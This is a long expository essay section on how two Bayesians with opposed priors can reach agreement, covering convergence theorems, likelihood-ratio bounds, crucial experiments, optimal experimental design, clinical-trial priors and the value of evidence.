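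Suppose two forecasters predict a coin toss, one giving heads a probability of 30% and the other 75%. Against each of them, Sceptic stakes all his money on a bet that pays in proportion to √(*q*/*p*), where *p* is that forecaster's probability for the outcome that occurs and *q* is the other's. If the toss lands heads, he multiplies his money by 1.77 against the first forecaster and by 0.71 against the second. If it lands tails, he loses against the first and gains against the second. In both cases the product of his two fortunes grows by a factor of about 1.25. After 100 tosses on which neither forecaster changes forecast, at least one of the fortunes must therefore have grown by a factor of more than 85,000, however the coin landed.

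For the next result alone there is also a bound that holds after any number of trials. Vovk's version, rewritten for forecasts of heads or tails, is that Sceptic can ensure

ln K₁ + ln K₂ ≥ the sum of (pᵢ − qᵢ)² over all tosses so far

where K₁ and K₂ are his two fortunes and pᵢ and qᵢ are the two forecasts for toss *i*. Two people who stay ten percentage points apart for 1,000 tosses give a sum of 10, so Sceptic has multiplied his money at least 148 times against one of them. There is no comparable bound yet for forecasts of the whole future, and Vovk names this as a direction for further research.

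By the theorem, the dispute between Ann, who is certain that the coin is fair, and Bo, who has an even spread, also has a loser, because the distance between them stays at 1. If 600 of 1,000 tosses land heads, Sceptic can bet against Ann using Bo's forecasts and multiply his stake by more than twenty million. If the coin is fair, he can bet against Bo using Ann's forecasts, but his stake grows much more slowly, by a factor of about 80 after 10,000 tosses that come out half heads. He cannot make the loser concede, though. Ann gives fairness probability 1, so she would attribute even a twenty-million-fold loss to bad luck.

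### Certainty by one's own lights

One of Earman's two complaints about the classic theorems, in *Bayes or Bust?* (1992), was that they give no rate of convergence. The simulations support him. QuantEcon drew 80 coins at random from the sceptic's own prior, so that the Blackwell–Dubins theorem applied, and the average distance between sceptic and optimist was still 0.49 after 500 tosses and 0.30 after 2,000. Convergence was slowest for coins that almost never landed heads, a kind of coin the optimist had thought extremely improbable. The distance need not fall at each step. In a QuantEcon example with five possible states, it starts at 0.20, and one party should expect the first observation to raise it to 0.23, although the second observation reduces it to zero.

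Earman also objected to the phrase "with probability 1", or "almost surely", which he called "a rug under which some unpleasant facts are swept". That probability is Ann's own. The philosopher Clark Glymour had made the same point about theorems on convergence to the truth, which show only that Bayesians are certain they will reach the truth, not that they will. Someone who is certain that the coin is fair is also certain of being right in the long run, even if the coin is biased.

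This gap closes in simple problems. Belot recounts a theorem that David Freedman proved in 1963 about repeated independent trials with a finite number of possible outcomes. If a prior gives some probability to every neighbourhood of the true chances, then it will concentrate on them with probability 1, according to the true chances rather than anyone's opinion. Bo's even spread over biases meets this condition for every coin. The result fails when there are infinitely many possible outcomes. A prior can then be spread over all the hypotheses and still concentrate around a false one, and by one mathematical standard of what is typical, most priors do so for most hypotheses.

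Belot's main argument concerns still harder problems. Suppose someone reveals an endless string of 0s and 1s one digit at a time, and a Bayesian must judge whether the string consists of one block repeated for ever. Any finite stretch of digits fits either answer. If she is open-minded, meaning that no finite stretch can settle her opinion permanently, an adversary can show her a repeating pattern until she thinks repetition at least as likely as not, then irregular digits until she thinks it less likely, and so on without end. Belot proves that every prior fails to converge to the right answer on infinitely many strings, and that an open-minded prior fails on "typical" strings in a topological sense. Yet each prior assigns probability zero to the set of strings on which it fails. A Bayesian therefore cannot consistently think "this is a good way to approach the problem, but there is some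 chance that it will fool me for ever". Belot considers that thought perfectly reasonable, and counts the theorems as a liability for Bayesianism because they exclude it.

Adam Elga replied in 2016 that the theorems exclude this only for people who accept *countable additivity*, the rule that the probability that one of an infinite list of mutually exclusive events happens is the sum of their separate probabilities. Suppose Fay is 60% confident that the digits are coin tosses for ever, and 40% confident that they are coin tosses up to some point and all 1s afterwards. She thinks that point is equally likely to be anywhere, so she gives each particular position probability zero, although she is sure that there is such a point if the digits do turn into 1s. Countable additivity rules this out, but the other laws of probability do not. Fay expects any change to come after whatever digit she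 has reached, so no finite stretch of digits affects her opinion, and she stays at 40% for ever. She therefore admits a 40% chance that the string will turn into 1s and she will never find out.

Fay's modesty can make disagreement permanent. Suppose Gil gives the same two stories probabilities of 40% and 60%, the reverse of Fay's. He and Fay rule out the same events and see the same digits, but their opinions never get any closer. Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni (2014), in *Merging and Testing Opinions*, make the general point that, without countable additivity, people whose opinions were compatible at the start may disagree persistently. They note that Savage's axioms for subjective probability do not include countable additivity. *Deceptive Credences* (2020), which takes up the exchange between Belot and Elga, describes a worse outcome, in which a person's probabilities approach certainty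 in a false hypothesis.

In *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences*, Cisewski, Kadane and colleagues instead reject Belot's standard. In a topologically typical sequence of tosses, the running frequency of heads never settles down, so a person who tried to respect this kind of typicality would need extreme opinions about long-run frequencies before seeing any data. Cisewski and colleagues propose to count a scientist as modest if new facts can change the scientist's opinion enough to resolve disputes with rivals. This idea is more useful for Ann and Bo. Belot's difficulty arises for questions about an infinite string that no finite part of the string can settle, and he agrees that Bayesians do well with an ordinary biased coin.

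### Bounds that do not depend on the prior

Anyone planning an experiment needs a guarantee about a finite number of trials. James Hawthorne's entry on inductive logic in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contains one, the likelihood ratio convergence theorem, which has two parts.

Sometimes the rival hypothesis rules out a result that the true one allows, so observing that result refutes the rival. If each of *m* independent experiments has a probability of at least δ of producing such a result, the probability of refuting the rival is at least 1 − (1 − δ)ᵐ. If δ is 0.1, 29 experiments give at least a 95% chance of refutation.

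Where both hypotheses allow every result, as with the device, the evidence has to accumulate. Let D be the average weight of evidence per trial, in bits, that the true hypothesis can expect to gain over its rival, and let V be the variance of that weight. After *n* independent trials, the probability that the total weight exceeds *w* bits is at least

1 − V / (*n*(D − *w*/*n*)²)

provided that *n*D is greater than *w*. This is Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a quantity can fall far from its average. (Hawthorne replaces V with a larger figure that depends only on the most extreme likelihood ratio a single outcome could have.) If the device succeeds 60% of the time, D is 0.029 and V is 0.082. The likelihood ratio of 1,900 that brings both Ann and Bo to at least 95% is a weight of 10.9 bits. With 3,000 trials, the probability of getting at least that much is above 95%, and it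 is also above 95% if the device succeeds only half the time.

This calculation uses only the probabilities given by the hypotheses themselves, not anyone's prior, so Ann and Bo can both accept the bound before the first trial, as long as they agree on what each hypothesis predicts. The bound therefore meets both of Earman's complaints, at least when the truth is among the hypotheses they are comparing. Chebyshev's inequality also greatly overstates the chance of falling short. After 3,000 trials the real chance is well under one in ten thousand, so far fewer trials would be enough.

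## What makes an experiment decisive

Three thousand trials would almost certainly bring Ann and Bo to agree about the device, but they may not be able to run that many, and the second premise of the argument requires an experiment they could carry out. An old hope is that one well-chosen observation will be enough. In *The new Organon* (1620), the philosopher Francis Bacon called such observations "instances of the fingerpost", after the signposts at forks in the road. His Latin phrase, *instantiae crucis*, gave English the term "crucial experiment".

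One of Bacon's examples concerns the tides. Either the sea swings from shore to shore, like water in a shaken basin, or it rises from below, like water coming to the boil. If it swings, a high tide on one shore should accompany a low tide on the other. Observers had found that Florida and Spain have high tide at the same time, but Bacon saw that this does not refute the basin theory, because water driven in from another ocean could raise both shores of the Atlantic together, as a river rises on both banks. He proposed asking the people of Panama and Lima whether the Pacific is also high at that hour. If it is, there is nowhere the extra water could have come from, and the basin theory must be rejected. Simultaneous high tides in both oceans would be much less probable on the basin theory than on its rival, whereas simultaneous high tides in Florida and Spain are about equally probable on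 either.

Bacon added that this reasoning takes a motionless earth for granted. (The physicist Pierre Duhem later denied that crucial experiments exist, because every prediction depends on background assumptions of this kind.)

The problem with another of Bacon's signposts is that the effect was too small to detect with the clocks of his time. To test whether the earth attracts heavy bodies, he proposed setting a clock driven by lead weights to agree with one driven by a spring, then carrying the first up a high steeple. If the earth attracts the weights, it should attract them less strongly up there, and the clock should run slow. He was right about the direction, but a steeple 100 metres high reduces a weight by only about three parts in 100,000, which would slow the clock by a second or two a day. Clocks of Bacon's time drifted by many minutes a day, so he would have seen much the same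 thing whichever theory was true.

### Discriminating and decisive

The second premise requires only an experiment that *discriminates* between the hypotheses, meaning that some outcome is more probable under one than under the other. Bacon's clock meets this weak requirement, and so does a single trial of Ann and Bo's device.

To call an experiment *decisive*, Ann and Bo must first fix two numbers. One is the confidence *c* that they will count as agreement. The other is the risk ε they will accept that luck prevents it. The experiment is decisive for them if, whichever hypothesis is true,

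P(both end above *c* in the same hypothesis) ≥ 1 − ε

Below, *c* and 1 − ε are both 95%, but *c* describes Ann's and Bo's opinions after the experiment, while 1 − ε describes how reliably the experiment produces such opinions.

Whether an experiment is decisive depends on the prior odds of the people it has to convince. Ann and Bo need a likelihood ratio of 1,900 in one direction or the other. More generally, suppose two people start with odds of *a* and *b* on H1, with *a* the larger, and each needs odds of *t* for or against H1 to be convinced (19 for a confidence of 95%). The likelihood ratio must be at least *t*/*b* to convince both of them of H1, or at most 1/(*ta*) to convince both against it. Either result will also convince everyone whose prior odds lie between theirs.

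An experiment can be decisive if one hypothesis is true but not if the other is. Suppose Bo were a milder sceptic, with odds of 1:10, and a test gave the right answer 99.5% of the time under either hypothesis. Its likelihood ratio would be 199 or 1/199, depending on the result. If H1 were true, the test would very probably favour it, raising Bo's odds to about 20:1 and putting both Ann's and Bo's probabilities of H1 above 95%. If H0 were true, the test could not settle the matter, because even a result favouring H0 would lower Ann's odds only from 100:1 to about 1:2, and she would still give H1 a probability of one in three.

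An experiment can also be decisive under one outcome but not another. In another of Bacon's examples, finding a single comet that travels against the daily motion of the sky would establish that such motion exists, but failing to find one would leave the question open. Similarly, suppose a signal appears 20% of the time under H1 and once in 10,000 times under H0. If it appears, the likelihood ratio is 2,000, which convinces even the original Bo. If it does not, the ratio is 0.8, and Ann's probability falls only from 99.0% to 98.8%.

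Both people could also end up agreeing on the false hypothesis, but the risk is small. Any result that favours H1 by at least 1,900 to 1 is at least 1,900 times as probable under H1 as under H0. The total probability of such results is at most 1 under H1, so it is at most 1/1,900 if H0 is true.

### How many trials it takes

The average weight of evidence per trial is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* between the two hypotheses' predictions. The textbook section *Reference posterior distributions* traces it to Good's weight of evidence, which Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler averaged over the possible results in 1951:

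D(H1 ‖ H0) = Σ P(x | H1) × log₂ [P(x | H1) / P(x | H0)]

The sum runs over every outcome x. For success rates of 60% and 50%, it is

0.6 × log₂ 1.2 + 0.4 × log₂ 0.8 = 0.158 − 0.129 = 0.029 bits

The divergence averages over what the true hypothesis predicts, so it generally depends on which hypothesis is true. For the device, the difference is negligible. For the signal that appears 20% of the time, a trial provides an average of 1.9 bits of evidence if H1 is true and 0.3 bits if H0 is true.

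Ann and Bo need 10.9 bits of evidence, and each trial gives 0.029 bits on average, so the average total reaches 10.9 bits after about 375 trials. But about half of all runs of that length will fall short by chance. For a 95% chance of getting enough evidence, Ann and Bo need about 850 trials. In 850 trials, 487 or more successes will make Bo 95% confident in H1, and 449 or fewer will make Ann 95% confident in H0. If the device works 60% of the time, they should expect 510 successes, and they will get fewer than 487 about one time in twenty. If it works half the time, they should expect 425, and they will get more than 449 about one time in twenty.

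They can also save trials by checking the running total and stopping once the ratio reaches 1,900 in either direction, which takes about 375 trials on average. The ratio depends on the results, not on when they planned to stop, and the chance of being misled is still at most 1/1,900 however often they check.

The table gives the same calculation for other success rates, in each case against 50% and with the higher rate true.

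| Higher success rate | Bits per trial | Average trials to reach 10.9 bits | Trials for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.53 | 21 | 40 |
| 60% | 0.029 | 375 | 850 |
| 51% | 0.00029 | 37,700 | 86,000 |

When two hypotheses make similar predictions, the evidence per trial grows with the square of the difference between those predictions, so a tenfold smaller gap needs about a hundred times as many trials. Ann and Bo would therefore do better to look for conditions where their predictions differ sharply than to repeat a test where they barely differ. If the device ought to work 90% of the time in a cold room, 40 trials there give as much evidence as 850 in a warm one. In *Economical experiments*, the economists Palfrey and El-Gamal (1996) recommended this approach for laboratory games, choosing designs that would distinguish between models in the shortest time rather than running as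 many experiments as possible.

The size of the gap in percentage points is not always a good guide to sharpness. Suppose the device has to predict which of two lamps will light, so that guessing gets 50% right. Ann and Bo could use 100 lamps instead, where guessing gets 1%. Ann may expect the device to get only 10% right on this harder task. The gap between her prediction and guessing shrinks from ten points to nine, but if she is right, each trial now provides 0.21 bits of evidence on average, seven times as much as before. The experiment then takes 52 trials on average if Ann is right and about 106 if Bo is. Fewer trials are needed because one success that guessing would rarely produce is stronger evidence than several that it would often produce. However, Ann has to commit to a figure for the new task, and Bo has to accept it as a fair statement of H1.

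### Choosing the experiment

Statisticians have a general way to compare possible experiments. Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, measured the information in an experiment by how much it should be expected to reduce the experimenter's uncertainty. He took the measure of uncertainty from Claude Shannon's theory of communication. For a hypothesis with probability *p*, it is the *entropy*

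−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

Entropy measures uncertainty, and for a yes-or-no hypothesis it is 1 bit at a probability of 50% and about 0.08 bits at 99% or 1%. The *expected information gain* of an experiment is the entropy now minus the average entropy afterwards, with each outcome weighted by how probable the experimenter thinks it is. DeGroot (1962) extended the idea to other measures of uncertainty.

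The gain depends partly on the prior because the probabilities of the outcomes do. Some pairs of experiments can still be ranked without knowing the prior. Suppose that under H1 the device succeeds 90% of the time in the cold room and 60% in the warm one, and under H0 it succeeds half the time in both. Anyone with results from the cold room could imitate the warm one by randomly relabeling them, reporting each success as a success 62.5% of the time and each failure as a success 37.5% of the time. The cold room is therefore at least as informative whatever the prior. David Blackwell compared experiments in this way. Lindley's measure can rank pairs that Blackwell's method cannot, but the ranking often depends on the prior.

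The prior does matter in the following example. Test A rings a bell half the time if H1 is true and never if H0 is true. Test B rings it half the time if H0 is true and never if H1 is true. Ann and Bo can each run one of the tests, once.

| | Ann's expected gain (99% on H1) | Bo's expected gain (1% on H1) |
|---|---|---|
| Test A (a ring proves H1) | 0.010 bits | 0.035 bits |
| Test B (a ring proves H0) | 0.035 bits | 0.010 bits |

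Bo prefers Test A. He gives its bell only about a half percent chance of ringing, but a ring would prove him wrong. He thinks Test B's bell will ring about half the time, but a ring would only take him from 99% sure of H0 to certain. By the same reasoning, Ann prefers Test B, which could prove her wrong. Neither has made a mistake, and they agree on every likelihood, but they would choose different experiments.

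Eleven runs of either test would settle their dispute. With Test A, a single ring proves H1, and eleven silent runs have a likelihood ratio of 1/2,048, enough to bring Ann to 95% on H0. If H1 is true, Test A will usually ring within the first two or three runs, while Test B will stay silent through all eleven. Ann therefore expects Test A to end the argument sooner, even though she expects to learn more per run from Test B. An experimenter who wants to learn something may have good reason to choose a different test from one who wants to convince somebody else.

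Lindley's idea also applies to scientists who want to know which of several theories is right. An early rule, which *GPdoemd* (2018) attributes to Hunter and Reiner, was to take the next measurement where the theories' predictions differ most. Box and Hill (1967), in *Discrimination among Mechanistic Models*, objected that this ignores noise and any uncertainty about the constants in each theory. Suppose two theories differ by 10 units at one setting, where measurements have a typical error of 20, and by 5 units at another, where the error is 1. A measurement at the second setting carries a hundred times the weight of evidence, because the weight depends on the square of the difference divided by the error. Box and Hill chose the setting expected to reduce the entropy of the theories' probabilities most, and updated those probabilities after each measurement before choosing the next setting.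 Their criterion in its usual form is the *mutual information* between the true theory and the data, which *Optimal Bayesian design for model discrimination via classification* (2018) calls the most popular criterion for model discrimination. It is hard to compute exactly, so Box and Hill derived an upper bound to use instead.

In 1983, Buzzi-Ferraris and Forzatti criticised the method for comparing the theories only with each other, which means it can favour the least inaccurate of several bad ones. Ann and Bo face the same danger if the device's true success rate is 55%, which they both ruled out. The weight of evidence then moves up and down at random, with almost no trend toward either hypothesis. After 850 trials, there is about a one in five chance that both of them are more than 95% confident in the same false hypothesis. If they continue until the likelihood ratio reaches 1,900 in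 favour of either hypothesis, they are certain to agree on a false one eventually, after about 1,400 trials on average.

A design that is very good at separating two theories can make it hard to notice that both are wrong. *Designing Test Information and Test Information in Design* (2019) points out that such designs tend to use only a few distinct settings, sometimes too few even to estimate the constants in the theories. Someone who doubts that either theory is right therefore has a reason to run some trials at other settings.

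Expected information gain is still the standard objective in Bayesian experimental design, including in *Efficient Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Expensive Computational Models* (2026) and *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026). *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (Rainforth, Foster and colleagues, 2023) describes the modern version, which needs only a prior and a simulator that produces results for any design. A computer can then search for the best design, run it, update the prior and search again. The main obstacle has been computation, because finding the gain from one design requires averaging over many simulated results and, for each result, averaging again over the hypotheses. Faster methods have removed much of this obstacle. Rainforth and colleagues warn, however, that the designs are only as good as the model of the experiment, and that a rule of thumb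 can work better when a good model can't be built.

All of these methods normally use one prior, the experimenter's. If Ann runs the software, it will optimize the experiment for Ann.

### Designing for someone else's prior

The person who designs an experiment often wants to satisfy someone else. For example, a drug company may design a trial that a regulator with a more sceptical prior will interpret. Etzioni and Kadane (1993) studied this case in *Optimal Experimental-Design for Anothers Analysis*. They assumed that the designer and the analyst share a *loss function*, which scores how bad each error is, but may have different priors.

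If the loss is the square of the error, the cost to the company of having to use the regulator's estimate has two parts:

expected loss = the company's own remaining variance + (company's estimate − regulator's estimate)²

The first part, the company's variance, would remain even if the company could use its own estimate. The second, the squared difference between the two estimates, comes from the disagreement. De Santis and Gubbiotti (2016), in *A decision-theoretic approach to sample size determination under several priors*, show that the second part shrinks faster as the sample grows. Suppose each patient's result has a variance of 1, the company's prior counts as much as 10 patients with an average benefit of 1, and the regulator's counts as much as 10 patients with an average benefit of 0. After *n* patients, their estimates differ by 10/(10 + *n*) and the company's variance is 1/(10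 + *n*). With 10 patients, the squared difference is 0.25 and the variance is 0.05. With 90 patients, both are 0.01, and with more than 90 the squared difference is smaller than the variance.

De Santis and Gubbiotti also let the trial's planner have a third prior. In one of their examples, the company's prior has a mean of 0.1 and carries as much weight as data from 20 patients, the regulator uses the average of the data, and the company's expected loss must not exceed 0.05. If the planner also expects a benefit of about 0.1, 25 patients are enough. If the planner expects a benefit of about 1, the trial needs 77, because the data the planner expects are far from the company's prior mean and it takes more patients to outweigh that prior.

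There may be many people to convince. In the doctoral dissertation *Towards agreement*, Burt looks for a sample size at which a whole class of Bayesians will probably reach the correct decision, and finds that their chance of doing so need not rise steadily with the sample. Ann and Bo's 90% device is an example. If the device really does succeed 90% of the time, they have a 96% chance of agreement after 40 trials but only 94.6% after 42. In both cases they can tolerate at most seven failures, and the two extra trials give the device two more chances to fail. A planner who wants the chance to stay above 95% however many trials are added should choose 43.

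Medical statisticians have used this approach to decide when a trial should stop. Spiegelhalter, Freedman and Parmar (1994), in *Bayesian Approaches to Randomized Trials*, recommend analysing a trial with a "community of priors" that covers the range of reasonable opinion, with a sceptic's prior and an enthusiast's prior as its rough limits. The sceptic thinks the new treatment most likely makes no difference, and gives a 5% chance that its benefit is bigger than the one the trial was designed to detect. The enthusiast expects that benefit, and gives a 5% chance that the treatment does nothing or does harm. For a trial with the usual error rates (a 5% significance level and 90% power), the sceptic's prior has the same effect as running about a quarter of the trial and finding no difference.

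The people monitoring a trial should ask whether good results would convince the sceptic, or whether bad results would convince the enthusiast. Spiegelhalter and colleagues describe the chosen prior as an adversary whom the data must disillusion before the trial can stop.

One trial tested a combination of two drugs, levamisole and 5-fluorouracil, in patients who had had surgery for bowel cancer. The researchers had planned for 380 deaths, and when they reported, 192 had occurred in the comparison of the combination with no drug treatment. The estimated benefit was 0.40 on the logarithmic scale that statisticians use for death rates. The sceptic's prior was equivalent to 120 deaths with no benefit, so the sceptic's estimate was 192 × 0.40 / (192 + 120), or about 0.25. Doctors had suggested that a benefit below 0.29, a 25% reduction in the death rate, would not justify the toxicity and expense.

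After these results, the sceptic was 98.5% sure that the drugs did some good, and the enthusiast 99.9% sure. But the sceptic gave only a 35% chance that they did enough good to be worth using, and the enthusiast gave 74%. The data were decisive on whether the drugs worked but not on whether to prescribe them. Spiegelhalter and colleagues thought the trial might reasonably have continued, and noted that European doctors had not adopted the treatment and were still running trials of it.

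### Agreeing on what to do

People often need to agree only on an action, and that can take less evidence than agreeing on a belief. Suppose the device costs £10 and will save its owner £100 if H1 is true and nothing if it is false. Anyone who gives H1 more than a 10% chance should buy it. Ann would buy it already. Bo needs his odds to rise from 1:100 to 1:9, which takes a likelihood ratio of about 11, or 3.5 bits. If H1 is true, that takes about 120 trials on average, compared with 375 for agreement at 95%. Both would then buy the device, although Ann would give H1 a probability of 99.9% and Bo only 10%.

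The saving is smaller if H0 is true. Ann's probability for H1 must then fall below 10% before she decides against buying, which takes a likelihood ratio of 1/900 and about 333 trials on average. If a mistake would be expensive enough, agreeing on an action takes more evidence than agreeing at 95%. If Bo would act on H1 only at 99.9%, he needs a likelihood ratio of about 100,000, which takes about 570 trials on average. The evidence needed for an action depends on how far the more reluctant person's probability is from the point at which they would change their mind.

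Lindley and Singpurwalla (1991), in *On the evidence needed to reach agreed action between adversaries*, analysed a problem of this type. A consumer has to choose between two decisions, such as accepting or rejecting a batch of goods. The manufacturer has a different opinion of the goods and offers to carry out an agreed type of experiment in the hope of changing the consumer's decision. They ask how much experimentation the manufacturer should do. The manufacturer uses the consumer's prior and stakes to work out which results would lead to acceptance, and its own prior to work out how probable those results are. In their companion paper on testing how long products last, Lindley and Singpurwalla (1993), in *Adversarial Life Testing*, require that the manufacturer know the consumer's rule for accepting or rejecting. Without it, the manufacturer could not tell how large a test would be worth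 paying for. (The consumer must also believe the report, and any suspicion of fraud limits how far even a huge test can move them.)

People can agree about what to do while still disagreeing about whether a treatment works, as a cancer trial in the late 1970s and early 1980s shows. The British Medical Research Council was testing whether misonidazole, a drug that might make tumours more sensitive to radiation, improved treatment of head and neck cancer. About a year in, it became clear that the drug could cause serious nerve damage. Doctors then decided that it would be worth using only if it increased the share of patients whose main tumour was under control after two years from 25% to 40%. By September 1981, the estimated effect was slightly unfavourable. Spiegelhalter and colleagues later calculated that a sceptic would have given a 0.1% chance that the drug met the doctors' requirement,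 and an enthusiast 1.6%. Their posteriors also imply that the enthusiast would still have been about 72% sure that the drug did at least a little good, and the sceptic only about 33% sure. Both would have agreed to stop using the drug, even though they disagreed about whether it helped or harmed. The Council stopped the trial without using Bayesian methods.

People agree more easily on what to do when they want the same things. For a trial of an intensive radiotherapy schedule called CHART, Spiegelhalter and colleagues report the opinions of nine clinicians, two of whom had priors that did not overlap. The clinicians also differed on how large a gain in two-year disease-free survival they would need before adopting the treatment. Some needed 10 percentage points, and one wanted 20. A trial that showed convincingly that the gain was 15 points would have brought their beliefs together but left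 them prescribing different treatments.

A designer who cares only about the other person's action may also prefer a small experiment. Patil and Salant, in *Persuading Statisticians*, consider a decision-maker who takes the success rate in the sample as an estimate of the true rate and acts if it is high enough. If the designer thinks high success rates are less likely than low ones, the best sample is the largest in which one success is enough to persuade. For a decision-maker who requires a rate of 30%, that means three trials, since one success in three is 33% and one in four is 25%. Bo would be much harder to persuade this way, because he multiplies his prior odds by the likelihood ratio. One success in three trials of the original device has a ratio of 0.77, which is slight evidence against it.

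## Why each side expects to win the test, and why it may not be run

The fourth premise of the argument is that Ann and Bo are both willing to run the experiment. An experiment that settles the dispute will prove one of them wrong, but each expects it to be the other. Ann gives H1 a probability of 99%, so she thinks a test that reveals the truth has a 99% chance of converting Bo. Bo thinks it has a 99% chance of converting her.

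### Why each expects the other to move

Kartik, Lee and Suen (2020), in *Information Validates the Prior*, prove a general version of this. Ann cannot expect evidence to move her own opinion in a particular direction, but she can expect it to move Bo's, because she thinks he is wrong about which results are likely. According to the theorem, she expects a more informative experiment to bring Bo's opinion closer, on average, to her present one. Bo expects the reverse. ("More informative" has Blackwell's sense here, in which the cold room was more informative than the warm one.)

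With two hypotheses, the proof takes a few lines. Bo's probability for H1 after the experiment depends on the result. Let E₁ be its average if H1 is true and E₀ its average if H0 is true. Since Bo cannot expect his own opinion to drift, these averages, weighted by his prior *b*, must give back *b*:

*b*E₁ + (1 − *b*)E₀ = *b*

Ann accepts the same likelihoods, so she agrees with Bo about E₁ and E₀, but she weights them by her own prior *a*. Her forecast of Bo's probability is therefore *a*E₁ + (1 − *a*)E₀, and subtracting Bo's equation from it gives

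Ann's forecast − *b* = (*a* − *b*)(E₁ − E₀)

By Bayes's rule, the results that raise Bo's probability are the ones more common under H1, so E₁ is never below E₀. Working out the averages gives their difference exactly:

R = E₁ − E₀ = (variance of Bo's later probability) / *b*(1 − *b*)

The variance is what Bo expects before the experiment. R is 0 if the experiment reveals nothing and 1 if it reveals the truth, and a more informative experiment never has a smaller R. Ann's forecast is *b* + R(*a* − *b*), so she expects Bo to move a fraction R of the way from Bo's prior to hers.

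| Experiment | Ann's forecast of Bo's average probability for H1 | Bo's forecast of Ann's |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99% | 99.01% |
| 1 trial | 1.03% | 98.97% |
| 100 trials | 16% | 83% |
| 850 trials | 97% | 3% |
| A test that reveals the truth | 99% | 1% |

These figures are averages and may differ from a typical result. If H1 is true, a typical run of 100 trials has about 60 successes, which leaves Bo at 7%. Ann's forecast for him is 16% because a few runs with unusually many successes would take him much higher.

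Ann and Bo make opposite forecasts about who will move, but both expect the gap between them to shrink. Kartik and colleagues show that this holds whenever the theorem does, even for the two sceptics, Bo and Cy, whose opinions move apart after a positive result. Suppose the probability of a positive result is 50% under H1 and 0.5% under H0. A positive result would open a 49-point gap between Bo and Cy, but Bo gives it only a 1% chance, and a negative result would halve the small gap they have now. He therefore expects the gap to shrink on average, from 0.98 points to 0.975.

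With more than two hypotheses, the theorem needs the hypotheses to have an order, such as success rates from low to high. One person's prior must favour higher rates in the strong sense that the ratio of their probability to the other person's never falls as the rate rises. The experiment's results must also have a ranking in which a higher-ranked result always favours higher rates.

The *Online Appendix to Information Validates the Prior* (2020) gives an example in which the second condition fails. Suppose a sceptic is practically certain that the device's success rate is 50%, and a believer is split evenly between 60% and 70%. A test reveals only whether the rate is 60%. The sceptic expects the answer "no", which would leave the believer almost certain of 70%. So the sceptic expects the test to move the believer's average estimate from 65% to 70%, further from the sceptic's 50%. The sceptic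 might reasonably ask for a different test.

### What people expect in practice

The economists Agranov and Detkova (2026), in *How People Think Others Update Beliefs*, tested the theorem on about 600 Americans. Participants estimated how likely factual statements were to be true, such as that rhino horn is made of keratin, the protein in hair and nails. They then received a signal, knowing whether it was accurate 65% or 90% of the time, and gave a new probability. For each statement, a separate group of 202 people learned the prior that a set of earlier participants had all reported and the accuracy of those participants' signals, but not the signals themselves. This group predicted the average probability the earlier participants had reported after receiving their signals, with a chance of a $10 bonus that depended on their answers.

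When predictors had nearly the same prior as the earlier participants, they expected little or no average change in the participants' beliefs, as Bayes's rule requires. When the priors differed, they expected the participants to move towards them, shrinking the distance by about 12 percentage points with the 65% signals and about 17 with the 90% signals.

The theorem predicts a much larger difference between the two sources. By the formula for R, if the predictor's prior is 80% and the other person's is 20%, the weaker source should close about 4 of the 60 points between them, and the stronger source about 32. In the experiment, the source's accuracy made a large difference only when the priors were more than 40 points apart. It made no difference for three politically charged statements, such as one about how much the United States spends on foreign aid.

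Agranov and Detkova trace this mainly to how people expect others to use evidence. When Bayes's rule called for a probability 10 points higher, participants' own answers were only about 6 points higher, and their predictions of other people's answers only about 4 points higher. Disputants who think this way will expect a test to bring their opponent closer but will see little reason to pay more for a good test than for a poor one.

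### Free evidence

I. J. Good proved in 1967 that a rational person should never refuse free evidence. Torsell (2024) points out in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* that Hosiasson gave an early version of the argument in 1931, and Frank Ramsey had sketched one in an unpublished note in the 1920s.

The proof compares someone who looks at the evidence before deciding with someone who decides without looking. The first can choose the best act for each possible result, while the second must take the same act whatever the result. By their own estimate, the first person therefore does at least as well as the second for each result, and so on average. They do strictly better if some possible result would change their choice.

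The device costs £10 and saves its owner £100 if H1 is true. Without a test, Ann buys it and Bo does not. Ann thinks there is a 1% chance that buying it is a mistake, in which case a test that revealed the truth would save her £10, so the test is worth about 10p to her. It gives Bo what he thinks is a 1% chance of a £90 profit, which is worth about 89p to him. If the test is free, both should want it.

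The philosophers Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, stress that looking is "free" only if it costs no money, takes no time and means giving up no other opportunities. The proof also assumes that looking doesn't change the thing being looked at. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, illustrates this with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and checks it by lighting it, which uses it up. The person must also expect to respond rationally to whatever they learn.

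Ahmed and Salow think the theorem can fail even when people do respond rationally. Their example is an unmarked clock with one hand and 60 possible positions, which you can read only to within one position. If the hand is at 53, you learn that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of these are even, so you think an even number is likelier, and you are wrong. Looking misleads you in the same way at every position, so you would do better to bet on odd or even without looking, or not to bet. The example depends on a disputed claim, that you can learn something without being able to tell exactly what you have learned. If you could tell exactly, you could work out that the hand was at 53, because no other position would have given you that evidence. Ann and Bo can avoid the difficulty by counting successes.

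Good's theorem concerns evidence that a person uses for their own decisions, but someone who cares about other people's opinions can have good reason to refuse a free test. Suppose a seller privately thinks the device has a 60% chance of working, and a customer thinks it has a 90% chance. By the formula for R, the seller expects any informative test to lower the customer's opinion, and expects a test that revealed the truth to lower it to 60% on average.

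Kartik and colleagues find a similar effect when sellers can pay for a public test of quality. Sellers with more favorable private information choose the test, so buyers treat that choice as a good sign. But until the result comes in, buyers overrate the least promising of these sellers, who is only just willing to take the test. This seller expects to lose more of that advantage when the test is more accurate, so more accurate tests attract fewer sellers.

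### Betting on the result

Ann and Bo can make the test more valuable to both of them by betting on it. Suppose they plan 850 trials and bet £10 each at even odds, with Ann winning if there are 468 or more successes, which is where the results begin to favour H1. Each believes they have about a 99% chance of winning, so each expects a profit of about £9.77. If the trials cost £15, they could split the cost and each would still expect a profit.

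The bet only moves money from one of them to the other, so their combined expected profit of £19.54 comes entirely from their disagreement. If they gave H1 the same probability, no bet could look profitable to both. They can settle a bet on the number of successes while still disagreeing about H1, which they couldn't do with a bet on H1 itself.

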